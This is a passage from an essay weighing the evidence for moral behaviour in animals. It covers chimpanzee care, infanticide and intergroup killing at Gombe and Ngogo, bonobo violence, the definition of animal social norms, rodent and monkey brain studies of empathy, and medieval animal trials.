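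Help that fits a particular problem, like Jakie's with the tyre, is better evidence of what the helper noticed. *Self-directed and prosocial wound care, snare removal, and hygiene behaviors* (Carvalho 2025) draws on more than thirty years of records from two chimpanzee communities in Uganda's Budongo Forest. Chimpanzees there licked other chimpanzees' wounds, pressed their fingers to them and put chewed plants on them. One removed a snare from another. They helped both relatives and non-relatives. A taste for blood could explain the licking but not the chewed plants. Chimpanzees also treat their own wounds this way, so the helper may be applying a habit to someone else's body, but it still has to notice that the other has a wound. Old wounds rarely make chimpanzees scream, so the helper is less likely than the rats were to be acting to stop the noise.

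Adoption requires much more of the helper. Boesch and colleagues (2010) described 18 cases at Taï in which adults took in orphaned young. Males did half of the adopting, and only one of them was the father. Some adoptions lasted for years. Boesch's team concluded that chimpanzees care about unrelated group members more than studies of captive chimpanzees had suggested. A passing urge to end an infant's crying seems unlikely to sustain years of care, though a liking for company might.

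The philosopher Birte Wrage argues in *Caring animals and care ethics* (2022) that ordinary parental care is enough for an animal to care morally. She draws on care ethics, which traces morality to close relationships instead of impartial principles. In her view, an animal cares morally if an emotion directed at another moves it to meet the other's needs intentionally, and if it takes responsibility for the future of that relationship. It need not examine its reasons, and others need not be able to hold it accountable. Care ethicists usually require reflection, to catch care that is smothering or misdirected. Wrage answers that the recipient can often correct the carer directly, as a baby does by refusing food. This works for feeding but less well when a mother favours her own young at the expense of a stranger's infant, which is not there to object. Adoption by an unrelated adult supports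 her case better than parenthood does, because natural selection favours parental devotion so strongly that critics readily attribute it to instinct.

When the elephant Grace tried to lift the dying matriarch Eleanor in Kenya's Samburu reserve, Iain Douglas-Hamilton and colleagues (2006) were already tracking elephants there by satellite. The tracks showed that several families, including unrelated ones, visited the place where Eleanor died in the week after her death. Elephants therefore take an interest in the dead beyond their own family, though these visitors may have come out of curiosity rather than grief. Curiosity is a less likely explanation for Grace's attempt to lift Eleanor, who was still alive.

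Some animals also stop fights between others. Jessica Flack and colleagues (2006) studied a captive group of 84 pigtailed macaques in which a few high-ranking males broke up fights without taking sides. When the researchers removed three of these males for short periods, fights increased and the remaining monkeys played and groomed with fewer partners. This is good evidence that this policing keeps the group together, but it gives little reason to think the males act from impartial concern, since disorder can also do a dominant male a lot of harm.

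Older male elephants have a similar effect, though it may have nothing to do with rules. In the 1990s, young bulls in South Africa's Pilanesberg park, orphaned by culls elsewhere and raised without older males, killed more than 40 rhinoceroses. The killing stopped after managers brought in six mature bulls. Their arrival also shortened the young bulls' musth, a hormonal state that makes males aggressive, so hormones may explain the end of the killing better than discipline does.

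### Infanticide and the Gombe split

Killing infants is common among social mammals. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) lists langurs, baboons, gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees among the many primates that do it. Males mostly kill infants when competing for mates, because a mother who has lost her infant can usually conceive sooner. Females tend to do it when competing for food or status. At Gombe, in Tanzania, Jane Goodall's team watched the chimpanzee Passion and her daughter Pom seize and eat the infants of other mothers in their own community.

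Infanticide and care can occur in the same animal group. Adriana Lowe and colleagues (2020) counted 33 attacks by community members on 30 infants in 24 years of records from Sonso, one of the two Budongo communities in which chimpanzees tend each other's wounds. They classed 11 of the attacks as definite killings.

Chimpanzees also kill their neighbours. Parties of males patrol the edges of their territory and attack when they greatly outnumber the chimpanzees they meet. In the early 1970s the community at Gombe split into two, Kasekela and Kahama. Over the next few years Kasekela males killed the Kahama males one by one, until the smaller community no longer existed. Goodall called it the Four-Year War. For half a century it was the only known case of chimpanzees killing former members of their own group.

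### The split at Ngogo

The second case comes from Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, where John Mitani and others have followed chimpanzees since 1995. The community of roughly 150 to 200 was the largest ever recorded. According to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community*, its members mixed freely for the first two decades of the study. Several adult males who may have connected its subgroups died in 2014. The next year the male hierarchy changed, and a Western and a Central cluster began to avoid each other. The last infant with parents from both clusters was conceived in March 2015. By 2018 the clusters were separate groups, with 83 chimpanzees in the Western and 107 in the Central.

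Between 2018 and 2024, Western chimpanzees killed at least seven adult males and 17 infants from the Central group. Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026) gives the rate as about 3,376 deaths per 100,000 Central chimpanzees a year. The median for other chimpanzee populations is about 100. The true toll is probably higher, because another 14 adolescent and adult Central males disappeared or died unexpectedly between 2021 and 2024 with no earlier sign of illness, according to BBC Science Focus' *A massive once-in-500-years chimpanzee civil war has broken out*.

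Many of the attackers had known their victims all their lives. *What can a chimpanzee civil war teach us about ourselves?* (Dunn, 2026) includes a 2013 photograph of two friends, Morton and Garrison, sitting together. After the split, Garrison was in the Western group and Morton was in the Central group. Members of the Western group killed Morton in 2024. Mitani, who had watched these males grow up and cooperate, told Prothom Alo that he found the violence hard to grasp (*Scientists stunned as chimpanzees turn on friends in killing spree*).

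Aaron Sandel, who led the study, thinks that if changing relationships alone can turn companions into killers, ethnicity and ideology may matter less in human conflicts than people suppose. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one split. Michael Wilson, a primatologist at the University of Minnesota who was not involved, asked what had made the relationships change and suggested competition for food or territory. Sandel's first impression is that food was not short, but his team is still investigating. Both men dislike the popular label "civil war". Wilson says the group split and then fought, with neither side trying to hold it together.

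The killings are weak evidence that chimpanzees have no moral psychology, because humans also kill former neighbours. *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* cites evidence that chimpanzees and human hunter-gatherers kill members of other groups at similar rates. The events at Ngogo do show that chimpanzee friendship has limits, since years of grooming and shared patrols did not protect the males who ended up in the other group. This counts against reading the pineapple experiment, in which chimpanzees stole slightly less from friends, as evidence of a loyalty to friends that doesn't depend on group membership.

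### Whether people caused the killing

Goodall's team had been giving the Gombe chimpanzees bananas, which drew large numbers of them to one spot and made them compete. The anthropologist Margaret Power argued in 1991 that this feeding had turned a peaceful society violent, and others later blamed logging, hunting and shrinking forests for the violence. If they were right, human interference would explain the raids better than chimpanzee nature does.

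Wilson and colleagues (2014) tested whether human impact explains killing among chimpanzees by pooling five decades of data from 18 chimpanzee and four bonobo communities. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, of which observers had seen 58 and inferred or suspected the rest. More males and higher population density predicted more killing, but human impact, measured by whether people had fed the animals, the size of the protected area and the level of disturbance, did not predict it. Ngogo, which people had barely disturbed, had the highest rate of killing, while Bossou in Guinea, among the most disturbed sites, had no recorded killings.

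This is persuasive about the general pattern, although 18 communities are few and a third of the killings were only suspected. The number of males also does not fully explain killing rates. According to *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees*, the Rekambo community in Gabon had just seven or eight adult males and a low population density, yet it killed outsiders at a rate of 0.8 a year, second only to Ngogo's 1.38. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* notes that the rate at Taï stayed low even when the forest held more chimpanzees than it does now. It attributes this to plentiful, predictable food, which lets Taï chimpanzees travel in larger mixed parties, so neighbours rarely catch anyone badly outnumbered.

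The new violence at Ngogo is harder to blame on people than the Gombe war was, because nobody fed these chimpanzees and the forest has been protected for thirty years. However, a respiratory disease that came from humans killed 25 of them in 2017. The two clusters had begun avoiding each other two years earlier, so the epidemic did not start the split, but it may have killed animals who still had companions on both sides.

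### Bonobos

Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, and they have a reputation for peace. Neighbouring groups often travel together for days, groom each other and share food. Researchers recorded the first clear case of lethal violence between groups on 6 August 2024, at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

One morning, while two communities were feeding in the same trees, four females and a male from one community chased and attacked Rose, a female from the other. Fifteen minutes later, a six-year-old from the attackers' community was carrying Rose's seven-week-old daughter, Rouille, who seemed unhurt. The six-year-old's adolescent brother then took Rouille, swung her by the arm and dropped her from about three metres. The siblings' mother, Chapman, eventually took Rouille, supported her while travelling and twice moved the infant's head toward her nipples.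 Chapman probably had little or no milk. Rouille died the next day, and Chapman carried the body for two more days.

Gareta García and colleagues do not think this was infanticide, because none of the attackers went for the infant and two of the three who carried her did so normally. They interpret Chapman's behaviour as adoption. Chapman seems to have been devoted to the infant, who needed milk, but never gave her back to Rose, although Rose was often in the same party. Nobody saw Rose try to retrieve her. If they are right about the adoption, an ape can evidently be tender toward an infant without knowing what the infant needs, and Wrage's definition requires the carer to meet the need on purpose.

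In some places, bonobos are at least as aggressive within their groups as chimpanzees are. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 zoo groups of bonobos with nine of chimpanzees and found no overall difference in how often they were aggressive. Among chimpanzees, males were more aggressive than females, while bonobo females aimed more of their aggression at males than chimpanzee females did. Field studies conflict, and one found about three times as much aggression among male bonobos at Kokolopori as among male chimpanzees at Gombe. Zoo groups don't meet neighbours at a border, so the zoo comparison doesn't challenge the main contrast between the species, which is that chimpanzees are the ones who raid and kill.

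### What makes a habit a social norm

In Tomasello's theory, only humans have social norms. Field researchers have proposed many possible examples in other animals, but the dispute over them stalled, partly because theorists disagree about what goes on in a person's mind when they follow a norm. *In search of animal normativity* (2024), by Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, proposes setting aside the question of psychology at first and looking for what it calls a normative regularity, "a socially maintained pattern of behavioural conformity within a community".

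A pattern of behavior is socially maintained, as in Tomasello's account, when rewards and penalties from others sustain it. These can be as mild as acceptance or shunning, and nobody has to intend them as enforcement. The punisher can also be the victim of the behavior it punishes, so the definition does not depend on the third-party punishment that chimpanzees failed to show in the laboratory. Animals that all drink at the only waterhole in a dry landscape show conformity, but thirst and geography explain it, and a solitary animal would drink there too.

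Copying is the main thing to rule out before crediting animals with social norms. Researchers taught wild groups of vervet monkeys to prefer either blue or pink corn by making the other colour taste bad. Monkeys that later moved to a group with the opposite preference switched, even though both colours were now edible. They may have copied the locals because the locals seemed to know which food was good. Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist with her own theory of norms, writes in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* that the monkeys would have a norm if they switched because residents rewarded the local choice or punished the other. Nobody has established that residents did either. *Apes have culture but may not know that they do*, a sceptical paper from 2015, suggests checking whether individuals conform less in private than in company, a test psychologists already use on people.

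Dog play is one of the better candidates for social rules in animals. Marc Bekoff argues that dogs play by rules. They invite play with a bow, hold back their bites, and let smaller partners win some of the time. Dogs that play too roughly lose playmates. Simoneau-Gilbert cites similar restraint in coyotes, which avoid biting hard so that the game can go on. This looks like social maintenance, since a rough player loses out when its partner walks away. But Erika Bauer and Barbara Smuts (2007) watched pairs of adult dogs and found that many played happily without taking turns at winning, so the pattern is looser than we would expect from a rule of fairness. It is also unclear whether shunned dogs become gentler afterwards. If they do not, their playmates are simply avoiding a dog that hurts, and the avoidance does not explain why the other dogs are gentle.

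Adult chimpanzees let infants take food, climb on them and interrupt them in ways they would not accept from a juvenile. This tolerance might be only a regularity, because an infant is small and poses no threat. To count as a norm, it would have to depend partly on how others respond to an adult who mistreats an infant. Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024), in *Human and nonhuman norms*, cite reports of bystanders protesting or stepping in when someone attacks an infant of their own group. Those reports are better evidence of a norm than the finding that zoo chimpanzees looked longer at films of infanticide, because, as Westra and colleagues point out, a viewer alone with a screen cannot reward or punish anybody.

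The 33 attacks at Sonso do not refute such a norm, since people also commit murder where it is forbidden. Indifference among the onlookers would count against it. Any norm would also have to apply only within the group, given the 17 Central infants killed at Ngogo. Westra and colleagues list border patrols and the killing of outsiders among the patterns that could turn out to be norms. A norm of that sort would not be kind, but there would be some evidence for it if a male hung back from a raid and then had fewer allies.

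The Mormon cricket, a North American insect that marches in huge swarms, is the most awkward case for the 2024 definition. Crickets that stop marching risk being eaten by those behind them. Because its members' reactions keep the swarm conforming, marching counts as a normative regularity. Most people would say that a cricket flees its neighbours as it would flee any predator, but Andrews and colleagues accept that marching counts. They made the definition broad on purpose, and then sort regularities by what produces them, from simple reflexes in crickets up to rules that people state in words. They describe the evidence for norms in animals as only suggestive so far.

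This definition is a sensible way to organise research, but if we found that chimpanzees have norms in this sense, we would learn only that they respond to social pressure, as crickets do. We still wouldn't know whether a chimpanzee thinks that a companion ought to behave differently. The definition is more useful for ruling norms out. If nothing happens to chimpanzees who mistreat infants, then tolerance of infants is not a norm, whatever the chimpanzees think.

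### What field records can and cannot establish

Most reports of kindness in the wild began as anecdotes, and observers write down what strikes them. They record a chimpanzee dabbing a companion's wound, but usually not one that walks past a wounded companion. Thirty years of Budongo records can therefore show that wound care happens, but not how often wounded chimpanzees receive it. Names add another bias, because "consolation", "adoption" and "war" suggest a motive before anyone has tested for one. Gareta García's team had to choose between "adoption" and "kidnapping" when leaves had hidden how the event began.

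Researchers have found ways to reduce these problems. To study consolation, they watch the victim of a fight for a fixed time, then watch the same animal for as long on a day without a fight. If others touch it more after the fight, the extra contact is probably not a coincidence. This method controls for how sociable the victim is, but it cannot show whether the others act out of sympathy or to smooth relations. Other researchers have run experiments, such as removing the macaque peacemakers and teaching wild vervets to prefer one colour of corn.

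Much of this behaviour cannot be studied in laboratories. No experimenter could ethically arrange for a mother to die to see who raises her infant, or set two groups of friends against each other. Captive tests also tend to last minutes and involve small amounts of food, so they may miss care that develops slowly within a relationship. At Taï, researchers had to follow the same animals for years and run genetic paternity tests to establish that almost none of the adopting males were the fathers. At Ngogo, researchers could recognise the split because they had recorded who groomed whom for two decades before it. A comparable record of every injury at Budongo, including untended ones, would show whether chimpanzees help those who need it most or mainly those they already groom.

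## What brain research shows about empathy and moral judgment

Neither experiments nor field records have shown whether animals that respond to another's distress care about the other animal or only want relief from their own distress. Neuroscientists can study what happens after an animal notices another's trouble and before it acts. Many of them argue as follows. People use certain brain regions when they feel for someone in pain. Other mammals have these regions too, with similar cells and connections, and the regions respond in a similar way when one animal sees another suffer. Humans and rodents probably inherited this arrangement from a common ancestor, so rodents probably have something like the feeling that goes with it. Keysers and Gazzola (2023) write in *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* that nobody can know directly what witnessing distress feels like to a rodent,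 but that the similar structures suggest some analogy with human experience.

This argument resembles de Waal's argument from parsimony, except that researchers can test parts of it. Its weakness is that most brain regions have several functions. The anterior cingulate cortex, the region most often linked to empathy for pain, also responds to many things that merely attract attention, so activity there does not prove empathy. Researchers get better evidence by recording single cells or by switching a region off to see what the animal stops doing.

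### Shared pain cells in rats

In *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019) first gave rats shocks, as in the 2020 lever study, but paired them with a tone. They then implanted probes in the anterior cingulate cortex of 17 rats and recorded neural activity while a rat watched another rat get shocks, felt a painfully hot laser on its own paw or tail, or heard the tone, which it had learned to fear.

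The team could follow 84 single cells while rats witnessed another rat being shocked, felt pain from a laser, and heard a frightening tone. Of these cells, 59 fired more when the other rat got a shock than when the shock went to an empty grid beside it. Of the 59, 28 also responded to the rat's own pain and 14 to the tone, but only three responded to both. So most of the cells that responded to both the other rat's shock and the rat's own pain were not just reacting to anything alarming. They were not just detecting squeaks either, since rats squeaked when shocked but not when the laser hurt them.

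Carrillo and colleagues then trained a statistical program to estimate from the cells' firing how strong a shock the other rat was getting. Without further training, the program could also estimate the intensity of a laser on the observing rat's own skin. A program trained on the observer's own pain could estimate the other rat's shock only when the team restricted it to 11 cells that responded to both the observer's pain and the other rat's. The rat's brain therefore seems to represent another rat's pain with part of the code it uses for its own.

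The team silenced the region in six rats and compared them with eight others. The treated rats froze less than the others while watching another rat get shocked, but just as much when they heard the tone. In the lever study, silencing the same region made rats more willing to shock a neighbour.

This is strong evidence for emotional contagion, but Carrillo and colleagues point out that it is not evidence that the observer understands the pain belongs to another rat. A cell that fires the same way for both kinds of pain cannot, by itself, distinguish the observer's own pain from another rat's. Twenty of the 59 cells responded to the other rat's shock but to neither of the observer's own experiences, and these might carry that information. They might also be tracking the observer's own danger. The team suggests testing this by making the surroundings feel safer to the observer. If the response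 fades, the cells probably track the observer's own risk, and if it holds steady, they probably track the other rat's distress.

### Consolation in voles

Prairie voles are rodents that form lasting pairs and raise their young together. Burkett, Andari and colleagues (2016), in *Oxytocin-dependent consolation behavior in rodents*, separated two voles that lived together and gave one of them five mild shocks over 24 minutes, out of the other's sight. When the two met again, the unshocked vole groomed its partner sooner and for longer than after a separation without shocks. The grooming helped the shocked voles, which were more anxious than usual if they rested alone but not if they rejoined their partners.

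Prairie voles consoled mates, siblings and unrelated cagemates, but not strangers. Closely related meadow voles, which do not form pairs, did not console each other. When Burkett's team blocked oxytocin receptors in the anterior cingulate cortex, consolation disappeared, but blocking them in a neighbouring region had no effect. A blocker that reached the whole brain left ordinary grooming unchanged, so the drug had not simply made the voles unsociable. Oxytocin is not the only chemical involved. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reduced consolation in another vole species by suppressing a serotonin supply to the same region (*Dorsal raphe nucleus to anterior cingulate cortex 5-HTergic neural circuit modulates consolation*).

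When a perforated barrier kept two voles apart, the observer's level of a stress hormone rose almost in step with its partner's. The observer's level did not rise when it could reach its partner. Burkett and colleagues suggest that consoling calms the consoler too. This pattern would appear if the vole wanted only its own relief, but also if it was worried about its partner and felt better once it could do something.

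Researchers studying voles have concluded that consolation requires no advanced cognition. This makes the capacity more likely to be old and widespread, but it weakens an argument that primatologists have made about apes. If a vole can comfort its partner without thinking about the partner's mind, a chimpanzee's hug is weaker evidence that the chimpanzee is thinking about another's mind.

### Mice and unconscious companions

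In February 2025, *Science* published two studies of how mice respond to an unconscious companion. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents*, found that a mouse first sniffs and grooms the body. If the companion stays still for some time, the mouse bites its mouth and pulls out its tongue, stopping when the companion moves. ScienceAlert reported that mice pulled the tongue in half of cases. They also usually removed an object that the researchers had put in the mouth. The treatment opened the airway, and the unconscious mouse woke sooner.

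*Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), published in Science Advances a month earlier, helps to explain why. The researchers pinched anaesthetised mice on the paw, back or tongue, and only the tongue pinch woke them significantly sooner. They traced a pathway from the tongue to a part of the brainstem that controls wakefulness. So the behaviour helps the companion, whatever the helper's motive.

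The teams identified different circuits in the helper's brain. Sun and Zhang's team found that the behaviour required oxytocin cells in the hypothalamus. The other Science study, *A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals* (Sun, Wu and Hong, 2025), found that cells in the medial amygdala registered a companion's unresponsiveness and drove the helper's contact with the companion's head. Mice treated awake but stressed companions differently, and their amygdala activity also differed. This suggests that mice have more than one response to a companion in trouble, but it does not suggest that they know what each response is for.

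Arakawa (2025) offers a simpler explanation in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*. In the first Science study, the unconscious and dead mice lay on their backs, while the sleeping comparison mice lay on their bellies. Mice seldom lie on their backs around other mice, so the odd posture and open mouth may have been enough to trigger ordinary grooming. Arakawa also argues that if we say these mice want to save a life, we should by the same reasoning say that mice that eat their companions want to kill. This second objection does less to undermine the rescue interpretation, because a species can be capable of both concern and cruelty, as humans are. Researchers could easily test the first by turning the animals over.

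Sun and Zhang's team saw mice treat dead companions much like unconscious ones, but Cao's team saw the behaviour only toward living mice. The neurobiologist Peggy Mason told Scientific American that the mice were disturbed and curious, not attempting a rescue. James Burkett, who led the vole study, told Michigan Public (2025) that no one can infer an intention to help from the observations.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct oxytocin signaling pathways synergistically mediate rescue-like behavior in mice*, found that a mouse's stress hormone rose when a divider kept it from an unconscious companion. Mice given a drug that blocks a stress signal were slower to approach the companion and licked it less. Licking also lowered the helper's stress. Helping seems to depend on the helper being upset, as with the sedated rats that left their cagemates in the tube.

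Helping may also be pleasant. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, traced the licking of injured cagemates to amygdala cells that connect to a reward area of the brain. Enjoyment does not rule out concern, since Kant's cheerful helper enjoys seeing people happy because he wishes them well. If the reward came when the cagemate recovered, even without any licking, the mouse would seem to value the recovery. If it came with licking, whether or not the cagemate recovered, the mouse may simply like licking.

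### Monkeys giving away juice

Steve Chang and colleagues recorded brain cell activity in macaques while the monkeys chose who would get juice. According to *The anterior cingulate cortex is necessary for forming prosocial preferences* (Basile, Schafroth and colleagues, 2020), the monkeys preferred giving juice to a partner over giving it to nobody, but preferred drinking alone to having the partner drink too. Both preferences vanished when a collection jar replaced the partner. A monkey that simply liked to see its partner drink should have chosen juice for both, so the monkeys' generosity seems to have depended on whether they were getting any juice themselves.

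Cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, responded mainly to the monkey's own juice. Cells in the anterior cingulate cortex varied more. *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates*, a review, describes one group there that signalled the monkey's own reward, another that signalled the partner's and a third that signalled either. The second group therefore distinguishes the partner's reward from the monkey's own.

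Basile and colleagues tested whether monkeys need the anterior cingulate cortex to care whether a partner gets juice. Six monkeys learned which images on a screen meant juice for themselves, for a partner or for nobody, and all six accepted more offers for the partner than for nobody. The team then destroyed cells in this region in three of them. These three still preferred giving when they saw the familiar images, perhaps out of habit, but the preference was weaker. With new images, none of the three developed a preference for giving, though two of the three undamaged monkeys did. The damaged monkeys still learned which images brought them juice, so they had not lost the ability to learn.

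Six monkeys is a small sample, and two of those with lesions unexpectedly showed a slight preference for filling an empty container. The lesions may have stopped the monkeys from caring whether a partner got juice, or only from learning which image delivered it. The monkeys also gave up nothing when they gave juice to a partner, so this experiment tests a much weaker motive than the experiments in which animals went hungry to avoid shocking others.

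### Moral judgment after brain damage

Humans can report what they think is right, so researchers can study moral judgment separately from helping. Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) gave moral dilemmas to six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that is important for emotion in decisions. In one dilemma, they had to decide whether to smother a crying baby to keep soldiers from finding and killing a group of hidden villagers. The patients were more willing than others to endorse such harm for the greater good. On dilemmas that arouse less conflict, they answered much like everyone else.

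Liane Young and colleagues (2010) found that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex were more lenient than other people about failed attempts to harm, including attempted murder. But such patients do not seem to have lost all moral emotion. In a study by Michael Koenigs and Daniel Tranel (2007), patients with similar damage refused unfair offers in the ultimatum game more often than other people did.

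The age at which the damage occurs also matters. Adults who suffer it usually still know the moral rules, even when they behave badly. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) described two people whose frontal lobes had been damaged before they were 16 months old. As adults they lied, stole and showed little remorse, and they reasoned about moral problems much as young children do. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that people need some of these emotional responses to learn morality.

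Psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness and a lack of remorse, is another case in which feeling and moral judgment can separate. Early work by James Blair suggested that psychopathic prisoners could not distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Later studies that made it harder to fake answers found that they mostly could. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) showed psychopathic offenders films of one hand hurting or caressing another. Brain regions that respond when a person feels touch or emotion themselves responded less in the offenders than in other men, but much of the difference disappeared when the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt. This suggests that their ability to empathise was more intact than their inclination to.

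These findings support Hume more than Kant on the role of emotion in moral judgment, since damage to people's emotional responses changes their moral judgments. But they also show that caring and judging are partly separate. A person with psychopathy may be able to explain exactly why an act is wrong and still not mind doing it. A vole that consoles a distressed companion may care about it but have little or no ability to judge right and wrong.

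### Frontal regions without a clear counterpart

If animals lack reflection, we might expect their frontal lobes to differ from ours. Franz-Xaver Neubert and colleagues (2014) compared the connections of 12 areas in the human ventral frontal cortex with those in macaques. Eleven areas had a plausible match, but the lateral frontal pole did not. This area lies behind the outer part of the forehead, and people use it when they weigh alternatives to what they are currently doing.

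In *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation*, Zoh, Chang and Crockett (2021) suggest that humans and monkeys share a network for valuing what happens to themselves and others. They propose that the frontal pole and nearby areas help humans choose between conflicting social norms, for example when loyalty to a friend would require a lie. This is only a proposal, and the frontal pole has many functions unrelated to morality. Zoh and colleagues also note that the temporoparietal junction, which people use to think about others' beliefs, has no clear structural match in monkeys.

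The lack of a matching brain area is also weak evidence that an animal lacks an ability. Rooks and ravens console each other although they have no layered cortex like that of mammals, so different brains can do similar jobs. Areas with the same name and roughly the same position may also work differently in different species. In *Inverted activity patterns in ventromedial prefrontal cortex during value-guided decision-making*, Papageorgiou, Sallet and colleagues (2017) found that activity in the macaque ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the value of choices as it does in humans, but in the opposite direction. Applying findings from human patients to monkeys therefore requires evidence that the area works the same way in both.

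### From shared distress to moral reasons

Brain research gives stronger evidence than behaviour alone of continuity in feeling between humans and other animals. When rats, voles and mice are exposed to another's distress, their stress hormones change and some of the cells that register their own pain become active. When researchers interfere with these systems, the animals help less or are less likely to avoid harming others. Someone who accepts such evidence of feeling in humans but denies that rodents feel anything similar needs a reason beyond the difference in species.

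Whether the rodents act for a moral reason depends partly on which account of moral reasons is right. The cingulate circuits are a good candidate for the reliable mechanism that Monsó's minimal moral empathy requires. But the same circuits could equally be at work in a mouse that just wants to stop feeling bad. Researchers can't tell from a recording of distress in the helper's brain whether the helper wants to relieve the other animal's distress or only its own.

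The most useful experiment would therefore combine the recordings with the escape test from human psychology. The vole would be able to retreat to a quiet nest where its stress hormone returned to normal. If it still went back to groom its partner, but not when researchers switched off the cells that respond to the partner's state, that would be strong evidence that it was concerned for its partner. The experiment would not answer Korsgaard's question about reflection.

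### What would count as evidence of reflection

Research on uncertainty comes closest to testing reflective self-government. Kentaro Miyamoto and colleagues (2017, 2018) trained macaques to bet on whether they had remembered something correctly. When the team temporarily silenced certain frontal areas, the monkeys bet badly although their memories were as good as before. Silencing one of these areas, in the frontal pole, impaired the monkeys' judgment of whether they had never seen an item. So monkeys have brain processes that assess their own memories.

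A similar result for motives would be important. Researchers could look for a frontal area that restrains a helpful or aggressive impulse when acting on it would hurt a third animal. Silencing that area should leave the impulse just as strong but unrestrained. Even then, the animal might only have two feelings, such as affection for one companion and fear for another, and act on the stronger. To rule this out, researchers would need evidence that the animal treats the impulse itself as a problem, for instance by taking precautions against it before it arises.

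Zoh and colleagues suggest that precommitment, such as a dieter keeping sweets out of the house, may be unique to humans. But Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green showed in 1972 that pigeons sometimes give up the option of a small immediate reward in advance, and so get a larger one later. The pigeons need not have known that they were impulsive, because the small reward may simply have been less tempting when it was still some time away. Better evidence would come from a chimpanzee that had hurt a friend in a fight over food and afterwards chose to eat behind a barrier, but only with that friend and when nobody could punish it. This behavior would be hard to explain unless the chimpanzee had some awareness of its own temper, though it would not establish that the chimpanzee had asked itself what it ought to do.

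## Whether animals can be blamed or punished

In a 2020 book, the American ecologist Carl Safina described a wild chimpanzee community in which a former alpha male named Duane had begun leading females away from the group to isolate them and dominate them for sex. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling, when he tried this with a female named Lola, she presented herself for copulation on the spot. After failing several times to make her follow him, Duane beat her and threw her out of a tree, and she died of her injuries. Safina attributes the killing to rage caused by frustration, since a male has nothing to gain by killing a fertile female.

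If a man had hit someone as the chimpanzee Duane hit Lola, few people would hesitate to say he had done wrong, and losing his temper would not be much of an excuse. On Korsgaard's account, Duane did no wrong because he could not ask himself whether he ought to hit Lola. Rowlands can say that Duane's motives were bad but that nobody should hold him responsible for them. Yet chimpanzees can restrain their impulses and foresee many effects of what they do, so Duane had some of the abilities that make people reluctant to excuse a man. If he did wrong, it seems someone could rightly blame or even punish him. European courts once punished animals for less serious acts.

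### The sow of Falaise

In 1386 a court at Falaise in Normandy condemned a sow for killing a child by tearing its face and arms. E. P. Evans, whose 1906 book is the best-known collection of such cases, reports that the hangman maimed the sow's head and forelegs and then hanged her in the public square. He received ten sous, ten deniers and a pair of gloves. Evans also says the sow was dressed in a man's clothes, but that detail seems to come from later descriptions of a painting in a local church, not from the record of the hangman's payment.

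Secular courts mostly tried pigs, which roamed the streets and sometimes attacked small children. Church courts dealt with the insects and rodents that ruined crops. Since they could not execute a whole swarm, they ordered it to leave and threatened it with a curse. *What If Animals Are Moral Agents?* (Bryant, 2025) cites the legal scholar Jen Girgen's finding that courts treated even privately owned animals as legal persons with a right to a skilled defence. The French jurist Bartholomew Chassenée reportedly argued in the early sixteenth century that the rats of Autun could not answer their summons because the local cats made the journey too dangerous.

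Judges also weighed the evidence against individual animals. At Savigny in 1457, a court condemned a sow for killing a five-year-old boy but spared her six piglets. The piglets had blood on them, but nobody had proved that they took part. The court seems to have been sincerely concerned with guilt, though it may have been applying its usual rules of evidence out of habit.

Historians disagree about the purpose of animal trials. Some people at the time did not think the animals were guilty. Around 1283 the jurist Philippe de Beaumanoir complained that lords who executed animals for killing people were wasting justice, because beasts do not know good from evil. Courts had a reason to execute animals regardless of guilt, because the Book of Exodus orders people to stone an ox that gores someone to death. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggested in 1987 that trials helped people make sense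 of an otherwise inexplicable death by treating it as a crime.

The economist Peter Leeson (2013) has a more cynical explanation for the church's trials of insects and rodents. The church got part of its income from tithes, a tax of about a tenth of the harvest, and threatened to excommunicate people who evaded them. The threat worked only on people who believed in it. Leeson argues that church courts used the trials to strengthen this belief where tithe evasion was a problem. Insect plagues usually end on their own, so villagers who heard a court curse locusts and later saw them leave could believe the curse had worked. This does not explain the hanging of the sow of Falaise, which involved no apparent supernatural power.

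Rowlands argues that if animals were moral agents, it would make sense to hold them to account, and that the medieval trials show how absurd this is. He told an interviewer that he assumes the trials were "just silly". They were. The sow could not follow the charge, instruct her lawyer or connect the gallows with the child. Those are reasons not to try her, but they don't show that she could do no wrong. People often blame one another for forgetting a friend's birthday or mocking a shy colleague, though nobody goes on trial for either. As Simoneau-Gilbert has argued, legal responsibility usually requires more than moral responsibility, so an animal might have some moral responsibility but no legal responsibility.

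### Resentment and the quality of a will

Most modern arguments that animals can be responsible start from the British philosopher P. F. Strawson, who based responsibility on ordinary feelings. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), he pointed out that someone who treads on your hand by accident may hurt you as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but you will resent only the contempt. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, indignation and guilt "reactive attitudes". They respond to quality of will, which is the good will, ill will or indifference toward others that an act expresses. In his view, to be responsible is, roughly, to be a fitting target of such attitudes, and people do not first prove that someone is responsible before resenting him.

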